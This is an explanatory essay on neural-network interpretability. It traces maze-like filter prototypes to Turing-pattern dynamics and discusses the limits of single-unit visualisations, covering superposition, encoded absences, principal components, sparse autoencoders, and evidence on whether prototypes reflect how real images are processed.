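Biologists have studied rules like this for decades. In 1952 Alan Turing showed that two substances that react with each other and spread at different rates can form regular spots or stripes, now called Turing patterns, even if they start out almost evenly mixed. In *An updated kernel-based Turing model*, Kondo describes a sufficient condition for these patterns, called local activation with long-range inhibition. Each point makes nearby points more likely to become like it and points further away less likely to. The example kernel does this because its values are positive up to one pixel from the centre and negative at two and three pixels.

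Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020) made the link to neural networks in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. In Young's 1984 automaton, each cell is 0 or 1. The rule adds up the cells within a small radius, multiplies this sum by a positive weight, and subtracts the sum of the cells in a surrounding ring. The cell becomes 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Young's weight makes the kernel (the full set of weights) sum to zero, so the cells can take the values −1 and 1 instead. The rule then has the same form as x ← sign(MᵀMx). Young chose a round kernel by hand, whereas a network's kernel follows from its trained weights.

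Kondo studied which kernels produce which patterns by simulating a grid of 200 × 200 cells. His cells change gradually instead of jumping between two values, but the results are similar. The spacing of the pattern matched the peak in the kernel's Fourier transform, whose values play the same role as the factors calculated above. He got stripes when the kernel's values added up to nearly zero, spots when the total was lower, and a connected network when it was higher, whatever the kernel's shape. For a filter, the kernel's values add up to the square of the sum of the weights, so a filter whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel meets Kondo's condition for stripes.

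### How close ReLU comes to squaring

A prototype search normally maximises activations after ReLU, not squared responses. The two are related, because for any response z,

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

Summed over all positions, the first part is half the sum of the responses, which depends only on total brightness. If the weights add up to zero and the filter has no bias, this part is zero away from the border. The search then maximises half the sum of the absolute responses, and the corresponding rule is x ← sign(Mᵀ sign(Mx)). The row + + − − gives the responses 4, 0, −4, 0. Passing their signs back through the filter gives 2, 2, −2, −2, so this rule also leaves the row unchanged.

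The two objectives can still prefer different stripes. For the filter (1, 1, −1, −1), the averages per position are as follows.

| Width of each stripe | Squared response | Response after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 8 | 1 |
| 3 pixels | 8 | 1.33 |
| 4 pixels | 6 | 1 |

Stripes two and three pixels wide score equally with squaring, but three-pixel stripes score higher with ReLU. The squared case therefore explains why stripes form, but predicts their width only roughly.

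If the weights do not add to zero, the plain sum pushes every pixel equally towards white or black. A kernel with a non-zero total has a similar effect in Kondo's model, where it turned stripes into spots or networks. By analogy, the prototype of an unbalanced filter might look like dots or a net. A bias also matters, because it moves ReLU's cutoff.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, varied the objective in a larger network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-19. They computed patterns that, when added to an image, change the activations of a whole layer as much as possible. They measured the total change by raising the size of each activation's change to a power q and adding up the results, so q = 1 corresponds to absolute values and q = 2 to squares. In one layer, increasing q from 1 to 5 gave clearer edge-like patterns. Since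 ReLU is closest to q = 1, a prototype computed with ReLU may be less crisp than the squared case suggests.

For the squared responses of a single first-layer filter, the stripe rule is exact. Tursynbek and colleagues needed more assumptions because they wanted it to hold for whole layers, at any depth, after ReLU. They considered small changes to real images. For such a change, each ReLU acts as a switch that either lets the change through or blocks it, depending on the image. They assumed that

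- all the switches in a layer are on for about the same share of images,
- switches in different layers are independent of each other, and
- how often two switches in the same layer are on together depends only on their relative position.

In a network's first layer, the first assumption alone makes the average update a fixed kernel, because averaging over many images turns the switches into a constant factor and leaves MᵀM. In deeper layers, all three assumptions together make it a fixed kernel.

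Tursynbek and colleagues tested the first two assumptions. In six ReLU layers, the share of images for which a switch was on varied between units by 8% to 17% of its average. To test independence, they measured how often switches in two layers were in the same state, and took 0.5 to mean that the switches were unrelated. This benchmark is only right if switches are on half the time. On average, switches were on 65% of the time in the first layer and 43% in the second, so independent switches would match 0.65 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.48 of the time, which is also the measured figure. For the next two pairs of layers, the measured figures are within 0.01 of the benchmark corrected in the same way, so the evidence for independence is stronger than it appears when compared with 0.5. They argued for the third assumption but didn't report a test of it.

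They also observed that different images barely changed the patterns, and even a batch of plain white images gave much the same result. This suggests that the patterns come mainly from the network's weights.

### From stripes to a maze

Stripes in a single row can differ only in width and starting position, but stripes in an image can also run in different directions. If the kernel is the same in every direction, vertical, horizontal and slanted stripes of the right width all score equally well. A pixel's update depends only on pixels within the kernel's reach, so distant parts of a noisy image can develop stripes that run in different directions. Where these parts meet, the stripes bend, join or stop.

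Simulations of other stripe-forming systems behave this way. *Growing stripes, with and without wrinkles* (Avery, 2018) used the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a standard model of stripe formation. From random starts, stripe direction was mostly set locally, and many defects formed along the boundaries between regions.

Zebrafish stripes can also form mazes. *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin* (Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers killed the pigment cells of striped fish and let them grow back. The new stripes on the tail fin had their usual spacing but no consistent direction, and formed a labyrinth.

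Giving the system a preferred direction removes much of the disorder. In *Growing patterns* (2023), a version of the Swift–Hohenberg equation that favours one direction no longer produced boundaries between differently oriented regions, although some stripes still ended abruptly. Simulations of tissue growth in *Self-sustained planar intercalations due to mechanosignaling feedbacks lead to robust axis extension* gave labyrinth-like patterns when two proteins spread equally in all directions, but aligned stripes when one of them spread more in some directions than in others.

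A 3 × 3 filter is large enough to produce a maze. For example, a filter with a weight of 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding places has weights that add up to zero. If white pixels are 1 and black pixels are −1, a white pixel in horizontal stripes one pixel wide has two white neighbours and six black ones, so the response is 8 − 2 + 6 = 12. The response on a black pixel is −12. Vertical stripes give the same values, but a checkerboard gives only 8 and −8, and an evenly coloured area gives 0.

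Bends reduce this filter's response very little. When a stripe turns a right angle in a set of nested L-shapes, the response still has a size of 12 at the corner and drops to 10 only at the two pixels next to it. Both the squared rule and the ReLU rule reproduce the nested L-shapes. If one part of the image has horizontal stripes and another has vertical ones, the search can therefore stop with the bends in place, which would produce a maze with corridors one pixel wide.

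For a filter that detects edges in one direction, the expected prototype is a set of straight stripes instead. If each of the filter's three rows is (1, 0, −1), for example, vertical stripes two pixels wide give a response of 6 or −6 everywhere, the largest size possible, while horizontal stripes give 0. Fischer and colleagues' paper does not list the weights of filter 2, so it is unclear whether that filter resembles the one with the positive centre. The calculation shows only that a filter of this size can produce a maze without detecting anything maze-like.

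Repeating patterns may also come from a checkerboard in the gradient, which *Feature Visualization* traces to pooling and to filters that skip pixels. The checkerboard can't explain the maze if the researchers measured filter 2 before pooling and the filter moves one pixel at a time, because no other layer comes between it and the image. In deeper layers, both causes may contribute. Comparing filters in the same layer should distinguish them, because a checkerboard from pooling has the same spacing for every filter, while the width of Turing stripes varies with the weights.

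### Larger networks and deeper layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed patterns for layers of much larger networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, and found them "extremely similar" to published prototypes of GoogLeNet's filters. The closest match was with an early layer called conv2d0, which they describe as detecting edges. They suggested that the similarity arises because both methods use the derivatives of a hidden layer to maximise responses. However, they judged the similarity by eye, and they computed each pattern for a whole layer, whereas each prototype was computed for one unit.

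If the Turing account is right, patterns should be larger in deeper layers. Two 3 × 3 filters in a row cover a 5 × 5 area of the image, and three cover 7 × 7, so the combined kernel grows and can support wider stripes. Tursynbek and colleagues computed patterns for each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19, using squared changes, and the typical pattern size increased with depth.

This agrees with the prediction but is not a strong test of it. They published the 15 images without measuring the widths. VGG-19 also contains pooling layers, which their derivation leaves out. When pooling halves the width of a map, neighbouring positions end up twice as far apart in the original image, so pooling would enlarge patterns from almost any cause. A network without pooling would be a cleaner test.

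A second-layer filter in Fischer and colleagues' network covers 8 × 8 pixels, because it sits above a 3 × 3 filter and a 2 × 2 pooling step. By the same reasoning, if its prototype is also a maze, the corridors should usually be wider than those in a first-layer filter's prototype.

### What a maze reveals about a filter

On this account, the width of the corridors shows roughly which spacing of light and dark the filter responds to most strongly. Smoothing penalties and the choice between squares and ReLU can also change the width, so it is safest to compare filters whose prototypes were made in the same way. If the stripes are straight, they show which direction the filter responds to most strongly. The maze also suggests that the filter responds to contrast and responds little to evenly lit areas. The corridors are pure black and white because of the limits on pixel values, not because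 of the filter.

A maze, like any striped image, contains both light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges, and it doesn't show which kind activates the filter. The filter (1, 1, −1, −1) responds to light followed by dark, and (−1, −1, 1, 1) responds to dark followed by light. Both have the same kernel, so the squared rule gives identical stripes for both. The same is true of ReLU without a bias, because a filter and its negative have the same sum of absolute responses. On MNIST, where digits are white on black, the first filter is active at the right-hand edge of a vertical stroke and the second at the left-hand edge.

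The location of the corridors is uninformative too. Like other prototypes of whole filters, a maze fills the entire image, including the corners, where handwritten digits rarely have ink. According to the supplement to Fischer and colleagues' paper, a prototype captures only "the global behaviour of the filter across all pixels", though the filter may matter mainly in one part of the image and for only a few digits. The rules they found for filter 2 identify such cases, like the top-left stroke that 4s and 9s share.

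Maximising a first-layer filter's response at a single position would avoid the maze. The resulting image follows the signs of the filter's weights, so it shows which side of an edge has to be light. It doesn't show which digits activate the filter, or where they activate it, because that also depends on the images.

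## What a single maximum leaves out

Even a prototype that shows a recognisable object describes only one input. In general, knowing where a function peaks puts almost no limit on its values elsewhere. A unit may respond moderately to something quite different from its prototype, or it may respond to several unrelated things. Some patterns may lower its activation, and a picture of the maximum leaves them out. Information about a concept may also be spread over many units.

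### The rest of the activation range

If a unit affected the network's output only when it was highly active, its highest activations would summarise it well. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how far this holds for ResNet-50. They switched off one filter at a time by setting its activations to 0, and ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network. They defined the filter's impact on each image as the average of the change in accuracy and the change in loss (the error measure that training reduces), each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the filter, and added up the sizes of the impacts from the top down.

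| Images included, highest activations first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 10% of images account for 31% of the impact, so highly activating images matter more than others, especially in late layers. But the top 15 images are so few that they account for only about a quarter of one per cent. Some well-known methods for describing units use just 15 or 100 images, and a prototype often has a higher activation than any of them. The measure of impact adds up every change, including tiny changes in loss on images that the network classifies correctly either way, so some of the impact at lower activations may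 make little practical difference.

Lower activations can also have a different meaning from the highest ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided each filter's activation range, from 0 to its maximum, into eight equal parts and counted which classes of image fell into each. Filter 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its lower activations come largely from dogs and similar animals, which someone who saw only the top images would miss. Filter 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

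Their remedy is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation on any image. They first estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either the dataset's labels or SigLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture. They then fit the weights to the whole activation range and keep at most ten concepts, adding each one only if it improves the prediction enough. For filter 136, the version based on labels begins

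2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

An image with a 0.9 probability of skis and a 0.2 probability of a sled gets 2.60 × 0.9 + 1.97 × 0.2 = 2.73 from these terms.

To test the explanations, the researchers had a different version of SigLIP predict each unit's activations on 10,000 new images from the explanation alone. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, against 0.19 for the best earlier method. In a harder test, they replaced a unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, linear explanations averaged 0.07 and the best earlier method 0.02. Describing a unit's whole range of activations is clearly better than describing only the highest ones,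 but even these explanations leave out most of what the units do.

A more detailed description can also become hard to read. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) groups a unit's activations into ranges and finds a separate logical formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that this gives 15 concepts per unit, which interact in complicated ways. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, prefer high activations because low ones may lead to ambiguous interpretations. Both sides may be right, since an activation can affect the output without having a short description in words.

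### Several meanings in one unit

Filter 136 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things. The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has units by assigning each concept to a combination of units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes this geometrically. If we treat a layer's activations as coordinates, each concept has its own direction, and these directions need not be at right angles or line up with single units.

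For example, suppose two units, with activations u₁ and u₂, represent three concepts. Snow gives activations of 3 and 0, a dog gives 2 and 2, and a bird gives 0 and 3. The next layer can still tell the concepts apart. It can detect snow with ReLU(u₁ − u₂), a dog with ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 3), and a bird with ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snow detector | Dog detector | Bird detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
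| Snow | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bird in snow | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Two units can represent three concepts, and the detectors work perfectly as long as only one concept appears at a time. But a bird in snow activates the dog detector instead of the bird and snow detectors. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together.

The activation of unit 1 is 3s + 2d, where s is the amount of snow in the picture and d is the amount of dog. If the picture has limited room, so that s + d can be at most 1, the prototype is all snow. Its activation is 3, compared with 2 for a picture full of dog and 2.5 for half of each. This prototype does not show that the unit also responds to dogs. If the limit is instead on overall size, so that s² + d² can be at most 1, the prototype has s = 0.83 and d = 0.55. It blends the two concepts, and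 a viewer may not recognise either. Both problems occur even though the search has correctly found the image with the highest activation.

One remedy is to separate the meanings before describing them. Ji and colleagues take the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crop each to the region with the highest activation, group similar crops, and describe each group separately. This works if both meanings occur among the top images, but in a unit like filter 136, the dog images may activate the unit too weakly to be included.

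Another remedy is to replace the units with directions learned from a layer's activations, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 recruits, using real images rather than prototypes. They chose 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the layer's activations on those images. This method rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative amounts. They extracted ten patterns and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

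Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned pattern, and nine contrasting images that activated it little. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. On ResNet50, participants were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for learned patterns. However, the kinds of object shown made some trials easier. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could rule out the new image with a monkey in it. A second experiment matched the kinds of object in the two sets, and the gap widened, with participants right 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for learned patterns. On VGG16, with the same control, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%.

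The learned patterns affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so unimportance doesn't explain why people found them clearer. Scores for learned patterns also rose with depth in both networks, while the smaller trends for neurons were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that superposition makes single units in deep layers harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues admit, however, that matching the objects only partly solved the problem of easy trials. They also analysed each neuron's top images rather than whole layers, so the results don't show how clear the full set of directions in a layer would be.

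### Patterns that lower the activation

A unit can also carry information about what is missing from an image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. Let C be 1 if a concept is present in an image and 0 if it isn't, and let x be the rest of the image. A unit with activation f encodes the absence of the concept, in the context x, if

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0).

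A unit can encode the absence of a concept. Adding the concept to the input then lowers the unit's activation, so a high activation is evidence that the concept is missing. To do this, the unit needs a negative weight from a concept detector in the layer below and something that activates it when the concept is missing, such as a second concept or a positive bias.

Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with a model of motion detection in flies. Rightward motion activates some neurons in the fruit fly, and leftward motion inhibits them. This helps the fly distinguish something moving to the right from an approaching predator, which creates motion in several directions at once. In the researchers' small hand-built network, one output subtracts leftward motion q from rightward motion p. The output p − q is 1 − 0 = 1 when motion is only to the right and 1 − 1 = 0 when there is motion both ways.

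A unit that outputs p and one that outputs p − q both reach their maximum of 1 with pure rightward motion. One picture can therefore serve as the prototype of both, even though only the second unit responds to leftward motion. The lowest value of p is 0, while p − q can fall to −1, and the input that produces −1 shows leftward motion.

If a unit takes pixels directly as input, its prototype can show that something is absent. For example, the three-pixel unit with a weight of −1 on its middle pixel had a prototype with a dark middle pixel. The prototype of a unit deeper in a network doesn't show what is absent. If a unit responds to Irish setters and is inhibited by the snouts of other breeds, its prototype shows an Irish setter but not which snouts are missing.

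Networks can learn such units in training. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. Both kinds also contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. The "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from the channel that responded to green. The patches that activated this output most showed only the other colours, although the output depended on green. The patches that activated it least showed a green pixel.

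The researchers then tested ImageNet networks. For every channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 validation images that activated it most. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch from a real photograph into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. They used random patches as a control, because pasting anything into a photograph covers part of it and makes it slightly unnatural.

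| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

On VGG19, a random patch lowers the mean activation by 0.30, and a least-activating patch lowers it by 2.04. The drop on ResNet-50 is proportionally larger. The transformer's numbers cannot be compared with these because the researchers recorded the lowest activation among the parts of each image instead of the average. Least-activating patches still lower the transformer's activation more than random ones do, but by much less than in the other two networks.

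Encoded absences seem to be very common. The researchers compared least-activating patches with random ones for each unit and found a statistically significant difference for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of the 768 neurons in the transformer. Earlier parts of ResNet-50 also showed the effect, though it was smaller in the middle of the network than at either end. However, a significant effect can be small, and the researchers had searched the whole validation set for the patches with the lowest activations. The averages also include negative values, which ReLU would turn into 0, so a strongly negative response inside the patch can lower the average without weakening the response to the rest of the picture.

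A further experiment on ResNet-50 tested how much this matters for the network's decisions. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches around the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Absences probably don't explain most of these changes, since a patch showing another breed also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the least-activating patches still changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

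These signals seem to help separate similar classes. In one channel of ResNet-50, the most activating patches showed Border collies and the least activating ones showed Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues picked such examples by hand, choosing three of eight patches because they formed a coherent set. For two of the three channels they illustrate, the full set of eight shows several unrelated concepts, so the absences a unit encodes can be polysemantic too.

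Their remedy is to minimise the activation as well as maximise it, and to use the value before ReLU, because afterwards every inhibiting input looks the same as an irrelevant one. The search is the same as for an ordinary prototype but runs downhill:

x̂ = arg min z(x), over all images x,

where z is the activation before ReLU. Olah and colleagues had already computed such images in 2017, but had not interpreted them as absences. Neuroscientists can use both ends of the range too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the visual system of monkeys by giving a language model captions of the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and asking what distinguishes them. A second image doesn't cover the middle of the range, however, and a minimum can blend or omit meanings just as a maximum can.

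Ignoring absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions in which every benign example had a colourful patch next to the lesion. A standard correction trained the networks not to treat the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But they still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, so they correctly identified only 17% of malignant lesions when the patches were placed on those instead. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%.

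### Information spread over many units

Separate pictures of single units can also miss a pattern that appears only across units. Suppose two units have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on three images. Each unit accounts for half of the total variance, but they always change together, so a single number, the position along the diagonal, describes both. Principal component analysis finds such directions. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

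Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the most important neurons with the most important components in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020, revised for publication in 2025). They wanted explanations to be interpretable and also complete, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network does. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the first 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations. Reaching the same share with neurons would require the 2,782 with the highest variance.

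This comparison favours components by design, since the method chooses them to have as much variance as possible. In a more informative test of completeness, Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons one by one, starting with the highest-variance ones, and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing neurons. The network therefore depends on the high-variance directions, although the neurons that vary most may not be the ones its output depends on most.

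To test interpretability, researchers made a row of pictures for each component and each neuron, showing inputs at successive points from one end of its activation range to the other. They showed 22 people each row in the correct order and in a random order, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. On average, people chose the correct order more often for components than for neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. These rows cover the activation range, which a single prototype does not.

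Other researchers doubt that components are easy to interpret. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls their lack of human interpretability a major bottleneck, because the method minimises reconstruction error and does not reward meaningful directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that much interesting information depends on context and may contribute little to the overall variance. It also criticises the requirement that components be at right angles. In the example of snow, dogs and birds, two units represent three directions, but only two components can be at right angles, so at least one concept must be missing.

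Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) had run into the same limitation in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They built 28 striped filters that differed in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of light and dark. Principal component analysis found the spacing and the order but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and doesn't need them to be at right angles, found all three. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, it found all seven properties the researchers expected, while principal component analysis found five. They judged by eye whether a row of pictures showed a property, which they admit is subjective. Non-negative matrix factorisation found none of the three properties in the striped filters but worked well in Colin and colleagues' experiments, so no single method is best for every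 purpose.

Prototypes can also represent directions if the search looks for an image that reproduces a whole list of activations instead of maximising one unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes this approach, and the tuning-dimensions paper used it for its rows of pictures. The search there maximises the average cosine similarity between the target list and the activations at each position in the image. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their overall size.

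### Units with one clear meaning, and learned features

Single units can still be useful. Filter 140 responds to birds across its whole range, and researchers have found neurons in several layers of GoogLeNet that detect curves at particular angles. We can also expect some units to have a clear meaning because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units are not arbitrary directions for the network, and aligning a concept with one of them can be useful. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, people were right more than three quarters of the time even for neurons.

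It is hard to know which units these are. Ji and colleagues divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by their median. They treat a high ratio as a sign of a well-defined function, because the neuron then responds far more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. They also test each proposed description by generating new images from it and counting how often these strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" passed with a rate of 0.98, while "small round beards" got only 0.26, although both came from its top images. Their descriptions for ResNet-50 averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Filtering out unclear neurons may account for part of this gain, and the test doesn't show what else activates a neuron.

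Many researchers now visualise learned features instead of the network's own units. They usually obtain them from a sparse autoencoder, which Yamauchi and colleagues also used to choose units for their prototypes. As *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes, the first half turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list,

z = ReLU(W(h − b)),

and the second half reconstructs h from z. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large values in z, so that only a few entries are active for any image. Each entry is a new unit, and the hope is that it has only one meaning. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the method to image encoders, image generators and models that combine pictures with language.

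This changes what researchers visualise more than how they visualise it. They can compute a prototype for an entry of z as they would for a neuron, and Zhou and colleagues did so with DINOv3, but top-activating images are more common. *NeuronEye* (2026), for example, shows the image patches that activate each feature most and masks the rest of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that top images work only when a feature responds to something in one place. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even a coherent set of top images may not establish that a feature affects the network's output.

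A learned feature may also lack a single obvious meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example from a network applied to bird photographs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the feature's activation was 6 for patches of sky and green leaf, 5 for a patch of grass, and 3 for patches of feathers. The feature may respond mainly to the background, but someone who saw only a top-activating patch of sky would probably call it a sky detector.

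*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes learned features without using the images that activate them most strongly. The method shows a plain white image to a vision-language model, artificially activates one feature in the vision part, and has the language part describe what it receives. Because the image is blank, the description can't come from objects that happen to appear alongside the feature in photographs.

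## Whether prototypes reflect how real images are processed

A prototype shows that an input can strongly activate a unit, but real images may activate it in a different way. For example, a "cat" output might respond to photographs because earlier layers detect ears, paws and fur, and to a prototype because thousands of weak patterns add up to an equally high score. The prototype would then reveal little about how the network recognises cats in photographs.

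*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network processes prototypes as it processes real images. Photographs of cats share features, so they should activate some of the same units in each layer. If a prototype of the "cat" output shows the features the network uses, it should activate many of those units too.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The researchers tested Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, with class prototypes made using Olah and colleagues' method. They chose class outputs because what each one should respond to is known in advance. For each layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank and measures how closely the two orders agree. The activations 0.1, 0.9, 3 and 0.4 have the same order as 0.2, 0.5, 40 and 0.3, so their correlation is 1.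 Unrelated orders give a correlation of about 0.

Even photographs of different things have somewhat similar activations, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

score = (P − D) / (S − D).

S is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and P is the average between a class's prototypes and its photographs. If S is 0.50, D is 0.40 and P is 0.42, the score is (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2. A score of 1 means that a prototype resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means that a cat prototype resembles cat photographs no more than airplane photographs do.

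The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a prototype may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they expected more agreement in the middle layers. Some rise towards the end is almost unavoidable, because the search maximises the output and the last layers feed directly into it.

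The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that comparing every pair of images would take about 1,800 years. They used ten random classes with ten prototypes each, compared only a fraction of the pairs, and averaged the curve over seven neighbouring layers. The "two thirds" figure therefore comes from a smoothed curve for one network and one way of making prototypes.

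Any unusual image might score badly, so the researchers also tested two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than prototypes were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores. But both collections are still photographs, and the researchers acknowledge that prototypes may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

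### What a high or low score means

A low score is evidence that a prototype produces its high activation through different units than photographs do, although the prototype still activates the output. The score provides little evidence about hidden units, which the researchers did not test. A first-layer filter, such as the one with the maze, has no earlier layers to compare.

A prototype's layout may also lower its score. The correlation compares activations position by position, so two images of a dog can seem dissimilar if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The scale accounts for such differences among photographs of one class, because their similarity defines a score of 1. It doesn't account for layouts found only in prototypes, such as copies of an eye filling the frame.

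A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its prototype shows a realistic cow on grass. The network would process this prototype much like a real photograph, so it would pass the test, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. Top-activating photographs have the same problem, although they pass by definition.

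### Why two extremes do not determine a function

Geirhos and colleagues also studied how much prototypes could reveal in principle. They considered a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Someone who knows f's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, which is more than a single prototype provides, must predict f at other inputs.

Guessing that a unit's activation is halfway between its minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for functions in general, or even for functions that a neural network can compute. For any method, some function with the same minimum and maximum makes the prediction wrong by at least half the range at some input. No method can guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the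 minimum, either.

A case with two inputs, a and b, shows the difficulty. Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b.

| Input (a, b) | 0.9a + 0.1b | 0.1a + 0.9b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have the same minimum value, at (0, 0), and the same maximum value, at (1, 1), so their prototypes are identical, even though the first unit depends mainly on a and the second mainly on b. Every unit of the form wa + (1 − w)b, with w between 0 and 1, has these same extremes. Its value at (1, 0) is w, so units with identical prototypes can have any value between 0 and 1 at that point.

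A single ReLU neuron can compute either of these functions, so they are about as simple as units get. Both are linear and rise as a or b rises, so knowing this in advance wouldn't help to tell them apart. The proof in *Don't trust your eyes* for linear functions of two inputs uses other corners of the square, and treats a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to identify the function. The example shows that it isn't enough, so prediction fails in more cases than the proof lists.

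### Assumptions that would allow prediction

Prediction works for a constant function and for a function of one input whose graph is a straight line, because two points determine the line. Knowing that a function is convex, like the sum of squared responses in the maze calculation, helps only a little. Even then, no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range, compared with half the range for functions in general.

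A known limit on how fast the activation can change is more useful. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most d changes the activation by at most L × d. If L is 2, the prototype's activation is the maximum of 1, and no pixel of a new image differs from the prototype by more than 0.1, then the new image's activation must be at least 0.8. But a photograph usually differs greatly from a prototype in at least one pixel, so this only helps if L is small. For functions of one input, Geirhos and colleagues show that once L is at least twice the average slope between the two extremes, the halfway guess again gives the best guarantee.

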